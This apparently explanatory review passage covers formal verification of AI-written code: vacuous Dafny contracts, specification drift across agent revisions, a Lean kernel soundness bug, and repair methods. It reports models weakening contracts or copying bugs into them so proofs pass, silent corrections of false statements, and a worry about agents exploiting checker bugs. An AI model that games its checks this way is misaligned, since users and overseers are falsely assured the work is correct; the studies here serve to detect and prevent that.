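These results come from one author's experiments on small games, with faults designed to escape a random test. Aguilar Martín chose the move-limit rule because it was rare and decisive, and built both Beacon and its faulty function by hand. The experiments therefore don't show how often such faults occur in practice, and the Connect Four search suggests they may be uncommon in simple games. The language models were mostly from the GPT-5.4 family, and newer ones might infer a missing rule from examples. None of these limitations changes the probability that a random test will miss a rare event.

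### When is a sample enough?

A test that covers every reachable state, as one did for tic-tac-toe, amounts to a proof that the simulator matches the real game. If a test covers only a sample of states, the sample has to resemble the situations the program will be used in, including those that skilled players seek out. The agent shouldn't have seen the sample before or be able to draw a new one each time it fails. The sample needs about 3/*r* cases to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects a fraction *r* of cases.

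Suppose one return in 40 at the online shop involves a voucher that would trigger the fault in the first version of `Refund`. Checking 120 past returns against the refunds that staff approved would probably reveal it. That check may be enough for small refunds. But customers who discover the fault will use more vouchers, just as a planner seeks positions where it can win, so past returns will understate the loss. The contract line `ensures r <= o.paid` rules out the overpayment no matter how customers behave.

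The Darwin Gödel Machine has to determine whether a revised agent will do better. This usually cannot be proved, so the only option is to measure it, and the practical choice is how many fresh tasks to use.

Proof wouldn't have caught the missing chess rule either. GPT-5.4 mini's simulators omitted the rule because it was missing from the written rules. A verifier using those written rules as its specification could have accepted a simulator for every possible position, and the planner would still have lost. About 120 random plays of the real game would have had a 95% chance of revealing the omission, because the real game enforced the rule.

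## What does an accepted proof leave unproved?

Most studies of AI-written verified code report the share of programs that a verifier accepted. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that this one percentage hides three questions:

- Acceptance: does the verifier accept the program?
- Binding: does the program's contract refer to the specification?
- Fidelity: does the specification say what the user wants?

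The researchers came to these questions while auditing their own system, VCG, which writes specifications and code in separate Dafny files. Dafny had accepted every component they examined, but in about 27% the contract did not refer to the specification. That figure is rough, since they say confirming it would require the original records.

### A maximum that is always zero

The paper's example is a method that should return the largest number in a list. In Dafny, a specification and a first attempt might look like this:

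```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int)
{
  r in nums && forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= r
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

`MaxCorrect` is a predicate, a function that returns true or false. It returns true when `r` is in the list and nothing in the list is larger. But the method has no `ensures` line, so Dafny proves nothing about `r` and accepts a body that always returns 0. Dafny still proves a few things, such as that the method terminates.

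Adding `ensures r >= 0` requires Dafny to prove that the result is not negative. The proof succeeds because the method still returns 0, even for the list [5, 3, 7], where the correct result is 7. The new contract also excludes the correct result for some lists, such as [−5, −3], whose largest number is −3.

Vempaty and colleagues catch both versions with a check they call the ensures-binding gate. It accepts a method if at least one of its postconditions *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ uses a predicate or function that the specification *S* defines:

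$$n \ge 1 \;\land\; \exists i\ \exists p \in \mathrm{Preds}(S).\ p \in \mathrm{Ids}(E_i)$$

Preds(*S*) is the set of names that *S* defines, and Ids(*E*ᵢ) is the set of names in the postcondition. The gate needs no solver and takes less than ten milliseconds per component.

Because the gate checks only names, it can accept a contract that is too weak or reject one that is correct. If somebody defined `MaxCorrect` as `r >= 0`, the line `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)` would pass the gate, and the method could still return 0 for any input. If the method instead spelled out the full definition of a maximum in its own `ensures` line, the gate would reject the contract.

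| Postcondition of `Max` | Does Dafny accept `r := 0`? | Does it pass the gate? | Does it rule out 0 for [5, 3, 7]? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | No |
| `r >= 0` | Yes | No | No |
| `MaxCorrect(nums, r)`, defined as `r >= 0` | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full definition, written inline | No | No | Yes |
| `MaxCorrect(nums, r)`, with the full definition | No | Yes | Yes |

### Accepted programs with no postcondition

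To see how often this happens, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a pipeline from *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, 2025). In the original pipeline, a user asks a chatbot for Python code. The chatbot writes a Dafny specification, which the user never sees, and describes it in English. Once the user agrees to the description, the chatbot writes Dafny code until the verifier accepts it, and the compiler translates the result into Python.

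Li and colleagues tested a request that contained a typo. They wanted a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three, but wrote *n* − 4 where they meant *n* − 3. The formula then had no value for *n* = 3, because it referred to a number before the start of the sequence. The model made up a value, and the verifier accepted the new definition. They could correct the mistake because the made-up value appeared in the English summary.

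The rebuilt pipeline used Claude Opus 4.7 and wrote ten programs for each problem in three Python benchmarks. In the table, the two postcondition rows give percentages of accepted programs, and the other percentages are of all programs.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Dafny accepts | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
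| Postcondition passes the gate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Passes the benchmark's tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, like the first version of `Max`, but most of them still passed the tests. On LiveCodeBench, Dafny accepted 9,731 programs, and only 5,819 of them (60%) passed the tests.

The prompt probably explains the missing postconditions. Its example, copied from Li and colleagues' paper, is a method with an English description and no postcondition, followed by test cases in `expect` statements. During verification, Dafny assumes that `expect` statements are true. It checks them only when the program runs, so the proof doesn't cover the test cases either. Opus 4.7 wrote programs in the same form as the example. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the habit of reporting acceptance alone rather than the pipeline itself.

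Li and colleagues didn't try a prompt that asks for postconditions, so the 1.9% doesn't measure what Opus 4.7 can do. Their paper also shows a contract for the number sequence that requires the result to match a recursive definition. That contract would pass the gate if the definition were in the specification file.

Programs with a postcondition unexpectedly passed the tests less often than programs without one (80.2% versus 94.2% on HumanEval). The smaller group has only 86 programs, and the model may have written postconditions mainly for harder problems.

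### Verified programs that fail tests

VCG runs the gate inside its repair loop. One agent splits a problem into components, and others write a Dafny specification, code and proof for each. The system then translates the result into Python or Rust. For the Rust experiments, Vempaty and colleagues counted a program as fully verified only if every component had an accepted proof and passed the gate. (Devices that skip a proof obligation are a separate problem, which careful pipelines screen for.)

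On MBPP-Rust, a set of short exercises, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed.

A weak specification is the obvious explanation, but Vempaty and colleagues don't claim that it caused every failure. Other possible causes include components that didn't fit together, errors introduced in the translation into Rust, incorrect tests, and programs that ran out of time or memory.

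That last cause can account for many failures. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) gave a model contest problems with ready-made Dafny specifications, then compiled the verified solutions to Python and ran the contest's tests. Dafny accepted 127 solutions to easy and medium problems, but 89 of these failed the tests. All 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications didn't limit running time, so the model could use slow methods that are easy to prove correct. Dafny's Python libraries are also slow. Rust programs avoid this problem, so timeouts may account for a smaller share of VCG's failures.

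### Testing the contract instead of the code

Hidden tests run the code, so they can miss a weak contract when the code is right. Post2Exe, the tool that Xie and colleagues built for VeriContest, runs the contract instead. It translates a postcondition into a Rust program that takes an input and a proposed output and returns true or false. A good postcondition accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. For `Max`, the postcondition `r >= 0` is too weak because it accepts the wrong answer 0 for the input [5, 3, 7], and too strict because it rejects the right answer −3 for [−5, −3].

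The right answers come from VeriContest's verified reference programs. To get plausible wrong ones, Xie and colleagues had a language model write five faulty versions of each program, used a tool to plant small errors, and altered some correct outputs directly. The median problem has about 270 right answers and 2,610 wrong ones.

Post2Exe can translate 85% of the benchmark's postconditions, and people review the rest, such as those with an unbounded "for all". When Xie and colleagues tested their own specifications this way, they found 60 that accepted wrong answers. One was for finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, where −1 means the number is missing. The specification didn't exclude other negative positions, so it accepted [−9, −8].

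Vempaty and colleagues ran VeriContest's end-to-end checks on the 1,316 VCG LeetCode programs that were fully verified and had passed the hidden tests. These checks include Post2Exe and a comparison of the precondition with the experts' version. Only 535 programs (40.7%) passed.

Most of the other 781 programs probably failed because of their contracts, since their code and proofs had already passed. Some of those contracts may be usable, because a precondition slightly stricter than the experts' also counts as a failure. Even so, contract problems seem to be much more common than one would guess from the 14.82% failure rate on hidden tests.

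A weak contract does no harm to someone who runs a correct program once, but it matters more to an agent that keeps revising the program, because the contract is supposed to stop later versions from going wrong. The online shop could test its contract before that happens, using past orders and refunds that staff approved. If one of those refunds were changed from 50 to 0, the contract of `Refund` would still accept it, which would show that the contract is too weak.

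Asking a language model to review the contract is easier but less reliable. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex judged specifications that it had written itself. It accepted 49 of the 191 that concrete test cases had already shown to be wrong.

### When a proof is vacuous

A proof is vacuous if no input meets the precondition, as with `PayLateFaulty`, or if every output meets the postcondition. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, test for both cases by asking Verus to prove one of two statements about the contract:

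$$\Phi \equiv \mathit{false} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Psi \equiv \mathit{true}$$

If either proof succeeds, the contract is certainly defective. But the check would miss `r >= 0` in the contract of `Max`, because that condition rules out some outputs.

The researchers added tests with right and wrong answers and a comparison with a reference contract. They applied all the checks to 13,716 Verus programs from four AI workflows. Only 42.3% of the programs that Verus accepted passed every check. The tests rejected 23.6% of the accepted programs. Of the programs that passed the tests, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. Some of the rest may also be equivalent, since a failed proof doesn't show that they differ.

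One contract that failed was for a method that returns a shortest list from a collection. It required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], the method could return [9] and still satisfy the contract.

Reviewers labelled 36 of 61 suspicious-looking reference contracts as probably defective. Repairing one of them turned 10 of its 11 "failures" into matches, so some of the flags in the 42.3% figure come from errors in the benchmark.

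A vacuous proof can also arise when a model translates a false statement into formal language. Tolmach and Klaus cite an example that starts with a deliberate arithmetic error:

$$3^x = 5, \quad \text{so} \quad 3^{x+2} = 51$$

The right answer is 45. The translating model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so Lean can prove the false conclusion from this impossible assumption.

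*FaithformBench* (2026) tested eight translation systems on 12,784 reasoning steps and altered versions of them. All four models trained specially for translation often silently corrected wrong statements. General-purpose models did this much less. These corrections are harmful because they hide errors that a failed proof would have revealed to the user.

Faulty code can mislead a model in a similar way. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a written requirement and a C program that might be wrong. The program was wrong in 903 of the 1,403 cases, and in those cases a faithful specification should have made verification fail. Some of these programs passed anyway, either because the specification was too weak or because it described what the code did instead of what was required. Given the first version of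 `Refund`, for example, a model might specify that the refund equals the sum of the prices. The proof would then succeed even though the voucher customer would still get 50.

### When the checker is wrong

The results above all depend on the verifier accepting only valid proofs. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid one. Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", from which any theorem follows.

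Skybrian, a user of the forum Tildes, quotes at length from the official account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug involved types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose nodes hold lists of trees. The kernel builds a helper type for these. If none of the original type's fields used one of its parameters, the kernel dropped that parameter from the helper type without checking it, so a nonsensical expression there could go unnoticed. Lean normally catches such an expression earlier, but a program can bypass that step by sending the definition straight to the kernel. The fault was in the kernel's code and did not affect the logic behind Lean.

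Lean's developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says that the exploit worked even with `comparator`, the tool that Lean recommends for unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Kumar's disproof also got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, by using a different bug. That bug was already fixed in the current version of nanoda, which would have rejected the disproof.

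*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a brief surge in kernel bugs that year, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug to avoid writing a hard proof, but Breitner hadn't seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. By December, Lean users could choose from 36 checkers. One of them, Breitner's con-leche, comes with a proof that it accepts only valid proofs, and mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

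Dafny's users have to trust its translator and compiler as well as the solver. According to *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025), apparently nobody had verified the translator or the compiler from the ground up before.

For an agent that writes refund code, a wrong contract is still a much more likely problem than a wrong checker. The Lean exploit required a carefully built proof. In *VerusEval*, more than half of the accepted programs were flagged or didn't complete the checks.

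### Four questions about a Lean proof

A blog for mathematicians who use Lean offers a practical routine in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* sums up its four questions about any machine-written proof:

1. Does the Lean statement say what the author claims it says?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
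4. Does a second kernel agree?

Matching the statement to the claim usually takes a person. The Xena Project gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no whole numbers satisfy the following equation when *n* is at least 3:

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

The theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. Setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 solves the equation, so the Lean statement is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would fail and discover the error. If a statement is too weak, however, its proof succeeds and doesn't reveal the error.

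In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but a reader could easily assume so. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

Even an expert may struggle to read a statement that depends on many definitions. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions to understand the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups. The Xena Project's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

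Compiling the code can also be a practical obstacle. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and compiling it used up the memory on the author's computer, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The remaining checks are easier to automate. Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that the list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms, since anything else indicates an unfinished proof or an extra assumption.

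An agent's contracts are usually far shorter than these theorems. The shop's staff could learn to read "the refund is at most the amount paid" in Lean, though they would also need to check how the agent defined `paid`.

### The model and the running program

A true, well-stated theorem may still be about the wrong program. If an agent describes an existing Python program in Lean, the proof covers the description, which may leave out something the Python program does.

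The description can still help developers find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe the Claude Agent SDK in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for modelling systems. This led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Developers can confirm a bug by looking at the original code, but confirming that a program has no bugs is harder, because the agent may have left the error path that contains one out of its description.

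Such omissions are common. In SysMoBench, a test of AI-written TLA+ models, researchers asked Claude to model the part of the database Etcd that keeps its servers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the published algorithm that Etcd is based on, and the result passed every check. A model of another system, ZooKeeper, kept old votes in a set, whereas the real code overwrites them. TLA+ written by leading AI models scored close to 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

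Tolmach and Klaus recommend a mechanical translator where possible, because one repair to a translation rule fixes every program that uses it. It takes less work to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. *Specula* (2026) uses a similar method for TLA+, in which agents record what the real system does, check whether the model allows it, and revise the model or the recording code until the model and the recordings agree. Both methods check only samples of the program's behaviour, so they can miss rare cases, just as random games missed the chess rule.

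An agent can avoid the translation problem by writing the program in Lean or Dafny from the start, as with the compression library lean-zip. But the program still needs a runtime, the supporting code that handles tasks such as memory. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* explains how a 156-byte file could trigger the overflow in Lean's runtime. The file claims to contain 2^64 − 1 bytes of compressed data. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, but the total is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23:

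$$(2^{64} - 1) + 24 \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime reserves 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them. This runtime code is written in C++, so the Lean proofs about lean-zip assume it is correct.

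## How do errors compound when the specification drifts from the task?

Suppose the shop clarifies that its 30 days run from delivery. The agent then writes a new version of `Refund`. Dates are whole numbers that count days from a fixed start, and `total` is the combined price of the returned goods.

```dafny
datatype Order = Order(paid: nat, ordered: nat, delivered: nat)

method Refund(o: Order, today: nat, total: nat) returns (r: nat)
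  requires o.ordered <= o.delivered
  ensures r <= o.paid
  ensures today > o.ordered + 30 ==> r == 0
{
  if today > o.ordered + 30 { return 0; }
  r := if total < o.paid then total else o.paid;
}
```

The agent has used the order date in both the contract and the code, and Dafny accepts the method. A customer who ordered on 1 March, received the goods on 8 March and returns them on 5 April is within the shop's limit, because only 28 days have passed since delivery. The program counts 35 days from the order date and refunds nothing.

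Specification drift occurs when an agent changes the meaning of a specification while translating or revising it. Drift is worse than an ordinary bug because later work is checked against the changed specification.

### Why the verifier reports no error

Write Beh(*P*) for the set of input and output pairs that a program *P* can produce, and Beh(*S*) and Beh(*R*) for the pairs that the specification and the requirement allow. A proof establishes the first of these statements, while the shop needs the second:

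$$\mathrm{Beh}(P) \subseteq \mathrm{Beh}(S) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Beh}(P) \subseteq \mathrm{Beh}(R)$$

A program *P* that satisfies its specification *S* also meets the requirement *R* if everything *S* allows is acceptable under *R*. No verifier checks that condition, because *R* is an English sentence. If a revision changes *P* and *S* together, *P* can still satisfy *S* however far both move from *R*.

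The refund example has four possible combinations of dates.

| Date in the code | Date in the contract | Dafny's result | Is the customer treated correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Delivery | Accepted | Yes |
| Order | Order | Accepted | No |
| Order | Delivery | Accepted | No |
| Delivery | Order | Rejected | Yes |

Dafny rejects only the correct program. If a later revision restores the delivery date in the code alone, the proof fails, and the quickest fix is to put the order date back. Dafny accepts the third combination because, as with the zero-refund program, the contract doesn't specify when the shop owes money.

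Later revisions can then build on the mistake. The agent might add an email telling customers the last day they can return an item, and prove that the date agrees with `Refund`. It might delete the `delivered` field because no code uses it. When the April customer complains, an agent that consults the specification will conclude that the program worked correctly. Each revision is faithful to the version before it, so one error now affects the refunds, the emails and the handling of complaints, and correcting it means changing all three.

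Specifications written by experts can also let wrong programs pass verification. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes a study of three formally verified distributed systems in which researchers used a small patch to disable the code that filters out duplicate requests. The patched system still verified. With a similar change, a refund system could pay a customer twice. Another project found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, each of which let a wrong program pass.

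Translating a specification from one formal language to another can also change its meaning. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their benchmark's successful solutions by hand, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. For example, some Verus specifications for arithmetic on very large numbers no longer matched the Dafny originals.

### The arithmetic of many revisions

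The simplest model of drift assumes that each revision preserves the specification's meaning with probability *q*, independently of the others. The probability that all of *n* revisions preserve it is

$$P(\text{no drift after } n \text{ revisions}) = q^n$$

With *q* = 0.98 and 20 revisions, *qⁿ* is about 0.67, so about a third of specifications would have drifted. Keeping 95% of them faithful to the task over 20 revisions would take a *q* of about 0.9974, or one bad revision in 390. Only revisions that rewrite the specification count towards *n*. An agent that changes its code 20 times under a fixed specification can get the meaning wrong only once, when it first writes the specification.

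Real errors aren't independent. Suppose nine requests in ten are clear and never drift, while the tenth contains an ambiguous phrase that each revision has a 20% chance of misreading. The average revision still preserves the meaning with probability 0.98, but the share of specifications that survive 20 revisions is now

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8^{20} \approx 0.90$$

Fewer specifications drift than under the simple model, but those with the ambiguous phrase almost certainly will.

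Some errors also get repaired. Let *f*ₙ be the share of specifications that are faithful after *n* revisions, and ρ the chance that a revision restores one that has drifted. Then

$$f_{n+1} = q f_n + \rho\,(1 - f_n)$$

With *q* = 0.98 and ρ = 0.1, about 85% of specifications are faithful after 20 revisions, and the share levels off at 83% instead of falling towards zero. The source of ρ is hard to identify. In the refund example, the verifier doesn't contribute to it, and once the agent has deleted the `delivered` field, little remains in the program to suggest a mistake.

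Nobody seems to have measured *q* for formal specifications over many revisions. The closest data come from ordinary documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on files such as accounts, recipes and subtitles, drawn from 52 professional fields. Each task was an edit followed by its reversal, for example splitting a ledger by category and then merging it again. A perfect model would return the original file. The table shows how similar the files were to the originals after ten round trips, and how similar they would have been if the rate of loss had stayed the same as in the first.

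| Model | After one round trip | Predicted after ten | Measured after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |

Damage accumulated with every model, but more slowly than it would at the constant rate. One likely reason is that most files had fewer than ten different edits, so later round trips repeated earlier ones, and the content an edit tends to destroy was often already gone. The first score also predicted the last one poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after one round trip, but GPT-5 ended at 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 at 64.1%.

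These percentages measure how much of a file survived, so they aren't estimates of *q*. Newer models may lose less, and formal specifications may survive better than most documents, because 17 of the 19 models preserved Python files essentially intact. But Laban and colleagues describe the typical damage as sparse and severe, and a single wrong date in a contract would fit that description.

### Contracts written for faulty code

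A revision often starts from existing code that may be wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this situation with 1,403 C programs entered in programming contests, of which 500 were right and 903 were wrong. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with their reasoning modes switched off, wrote the contracts in ACSL, a specification language for C. The verifier Frama-C then had 30 seconds to prove that each program met its contract.

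The researchers sorted the contracts for wrong programs into four classes. The examples here are contracts for the first version of `Refund`, which adds up the list prices and ignores vouchers.

| Class | Proof | Why | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fails | The contract states the requirement, and the program breaks it | The refund is at most the amount paid |
| Wrong | Fails | The contract doesn't match the requirement either | The refund always equals the amount paid |
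| Weak | Succeeds | The contract is too loose to exclude the bug | The refund is at least zero |
| Misled | Succeeds | The contract describes what the faulty program does | The refund equals the sum of the list prices |

The next table gives the results for the 903 wrong programs. A contract is valid if Frama-C can parse it and its types are right. The last column counts valid contracts that the researchers' automatic method couldn't classify.

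| Model | Valid | Correct | Wrong | Weak | Misled | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 490 | 222 | 103 | 35 | 48 | 82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 | 156 | 6 | 27 | 303 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 513 | 219 | 109 | 33 | 36 | 116 |

Each model wrote a correct contract for about a quarter of the 903 programs. GPT-5.5 produced far more valid contracts than the others, but its count of correct contracts was barely higher. Many of its contracts used complex definitions that the automatic method couldn't handle, so the true count may be higher.

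Frama-C accepted 83 wrong programs with GPT-5.4 mini, 33 with GPT-5.5 and 69 with DeepSeek. It accepted few right programs too. With GPT-5.4 mini it accepted only 73, so more than half of the programs it accepted were wrong. The share was 47% with DeepSeek and 21% with GPT-5.5. Of all the programs in the collection, 64% were wrong, so a proof against GPT-5.4 mini's own contract was only slight evidence that a program was right.

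Incorrect programs were most likely to pass verification when they were simple. Among incorrect programs with no branches or loops, 43% of GPT-5.4 mini's valid contracts led to a successful proof, compared with 4% for programs with nested loops. Agents' everyday scripts are often short, and short programs are easier to prove things about, including properties the user didn't want.

Misled contracts outnumbered weak ones for all three models, though the split between them is less certain than the totals. To classify a contract, the researchers ran the program on up to 40 test inputs and recorded when it violated the contract. A program with a valid proof should violate its contract only if an input breaks the precondition, so this is an odd way to recognise a postcondition that copies a bug. Human reviewers sorted 150 of the contracts and reached similar counts, with 48 misled and 27 weak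 compared with 45 and 30 for the automatic method, but they often disagreed with it about individual contracts.

### When does repair help?

Contracts that copy the code are also the easiest to prove. On correct programs, 341 of 1,500 attempts produced a proof when the models were given only the code, compared with 277 when they were also given the contest problem. One problem defines a growing diamond of cells step by step, and the task is to count the cells in the *n*-th diamond. The program correctly returns 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied that formula into the contract and Frama-C proved it at once, as it would have done even if the formula had been wrong. When GPT-5.5 was also given the problem, it wrote a contract that followed the step-by-step definition. That contract was arguably more faithful, but Frama-C couldn't prove that the program satisfied it.

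When a proof fails, the model gets the same kind of error message whether the program is right or wrong, but the feedback has different effects. If the program is right, the fault lies in the contract, an invariant or the solver, and a change that completes the proof is usually an improvement. If the program is wrong, the proof should fail, and an agent that can revise only the contract can complete it only by weakening the contract or changing it to match the bug.

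Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this with a workflow called RULER. The model first derives the precondition and postcondition from the problem alone. It is then given the code, writes the contract, and revises it up to three times using Frama-C's messages. A language-model judge can stop the process while the proof is still failing if it rates the contract as matching the problem.

On correct programs, RULER raised the number of proofs from 277 to 364. On incorrect programs, the number of correct contracts rose from 676 to 799 out of 2,709, but the gain came mostly from the two weaker models. GPT-5.5's correct contracts fell from 256 to 251 after the revisions, although its valid contracts rose from 727 to 846. Its share of correct contracts peaked after one revision and then fell, so the judge evidently let the revisions continue too long.

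The rigour of a proof adds little when the contract is unreliable. HoarePrompt, an informal method, was better than proof at telling right programs from wrong ones. It has a language model describe the program's state in English at each point and then judge whether the program meets the requirement. On a subset of 557 programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the right programs and 6.4% of the wrong ones. In the main experiment, proof against GPT-5.5's own contracts accepted 25.2% of the right programs and 3.7% of the wrong ones. About 12% of the programs that HoarePrompt accepted were wrong, compared with 21% for proof. HoarePrompt used over four times as many tokens as proof.

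Wang and Sun (2026) warn in *From Natural Language to Verified C* that repeated repair can weaken a specification until it no longer captures the intended behaviour. Their system revises C code and its contract together, and after a successful proof it checks whether the contract still contains real content from the request. On HumanEval-X, a set of short programming tasks, 44.5% of the results passed both the proof and the check, against 5.5% for a single attempt without the system. The check rejects empty contracts, but it might well accept "no refund more than 30 days after the order", which matches the shop's rule except that it counts from the wrong date.

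### Repairs that break a right specification

A repair can also damage a correct specification. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Four language models translated logic puzzles, scheduling and optimisation problems, and planning tasks into formal languages that a solver can process. A solver reports an error if the translation is malformed, but it gives no feedback on whether a translation that runs represents the task correctly.

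A model can get more feedback by reviewing its own translation and then rewriting it. One round of this broke 1,006 of 8,559 correct translations (11.8%), more than it fixed. The researchers' own system, DRAGO, broke 110 of 8,528 (1.3%). If *q* took these values, 53% of correct translations would still be correct after five rounds of self-review, and 94% after five rounds of DRAGO. These percentages are only illustrative, because the experiment had one round of repair and later rounds might break the same translations again.

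DRAGO still uses a language model to write the repair, but ordinary code finds the fault. Some checks look only at the translation, for instance at whether each relation has the right number of arguments. Others rerun the solver to see whether the premises contradict each other or whether a plan could ever reach its goal. A third group compares the translation with the English text, checking, for example, that a problem that mentions five blocks has five in its formal version. If no check finds a serious fault, DRAGO leaves the translation unchanged.

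It keeps a rewrite only if the result still runs and has fewer serious faults than before. Other rules block repairs that succeed by weakening the problem. For example, a repair may not remove any goals from a planning task.

Self-review did so much damage because it raised many false alarms. On the logic problems, with two Claude models, it reported a fault in 90.6% of the correct translations. DRAGO did so in 42.6%, but its acceptance rule then rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Adding the same rule to self-review raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on average. With the rule in both systems, DRAGO's diagnosis added another 7.1 points, so the quality of the diagnosis mattered more than the rule.

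Overall, DRAGO was 12.9 points more accurate than the first translations and 8.7 points more accurate than self-review. For logic and optimisation, a translation counted as right if the solver returned the right answer, which can sometimes happen even when the translation is faulty. Vaccarino and colleagues also note that a translation that leaves out a constraint may run without any symptom, leaving DRAGO with nothing to diagnose. DRAGO would probably miss the problem with the order date in `Refund` for a similar reason, because the contract is consistent, well typed and contains the right number, 30.

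### How good is the first translation?

Most remedies try to get the specification right before much code depends on it, and they matter more when first translations are often wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the survey of 38 studies, concludes that translation is the main bottleneck. Language models write well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time, but on the planning benchmark Planetarium, only 24.8% of GPT-4o's translations had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. A verifier that works from a wrong formula can pass an unsafe plan, which the survey calls false assurance.

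Those two percentages are out of date. On a sample of 300 Planetarium problems, Vaccarino and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.7% without any repair. They also found that 58 of the problem texts contradicted the benchmark's reference answers, so the highest possible score was 80.7%. Sonnet had solved 239 of the 242 solvable problems. One round of self-review cut its score to 70.3%.

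On three standard kinds of planning problem, a good model now makes almost no translation errors. Contracts for programs are harder (GPT-5.5 scored 57% on VeriContest), and everyday requests are vaguer than either. The survey gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, since each rests on one or two studies in narrow fields.

### Freezing the contract and tracing its clauses

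Freezing the specification is the simplest protection against later drift. In Ma and colleagues' training system, a program compares the submitted specification with the original and catches any clause that the model has weakened, strengthened, dropped or added. Freezing reduces *n* in the formula to one, but it also preserves any mistake in the first version, which better code repair doesn't correct. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) tested a system that writes its own specifications and then repairs programs using a verifier's feedback, and found that an inadequate specification limited what the repairs could achieve.

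*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) links every part of a specification to a sentence about what the user wants, in order to catch mistakes in the first version. A language model splits the request into small requirements, each stating one testable property. It then writes three kinds of test for each requirement: outputs the specification should accept, outputs it should reject, and inputs the precondition should exclude. A table records which requirement each test belongs to.

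Lean checks the specification against the tests. When a test fails, the table shows which requirement is involved, and the model rewrites only the clause for that requirement. Once all the tests pass, the model writes further tests designed to break the specification.

In the refund example, one requirement would be "no refund more than 30 days after delivery". A good test is a refund of 50 on an order placed 35 days ago and delivered 28 days ago, which should be allowed. The drifted contract rejects it. This failure shows that the clause about time is wrong, so the model does not need to change the clause that caps the refund.

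The ablations suggest that the links matter as well as the tests. The scores are percentages of correct specifications on VERINA, a set of Lean programming tasks. Every setup except the one in the first row allowed up to 25 revisions.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.0 | 29.3 |
| Revision after self-review | 72.2 | 27.0 |
| Revision after tests, without separate requirements | 73.8 | 20.9 |
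| Full method without the final tests | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| Full method | 86.6 | 50.3 |

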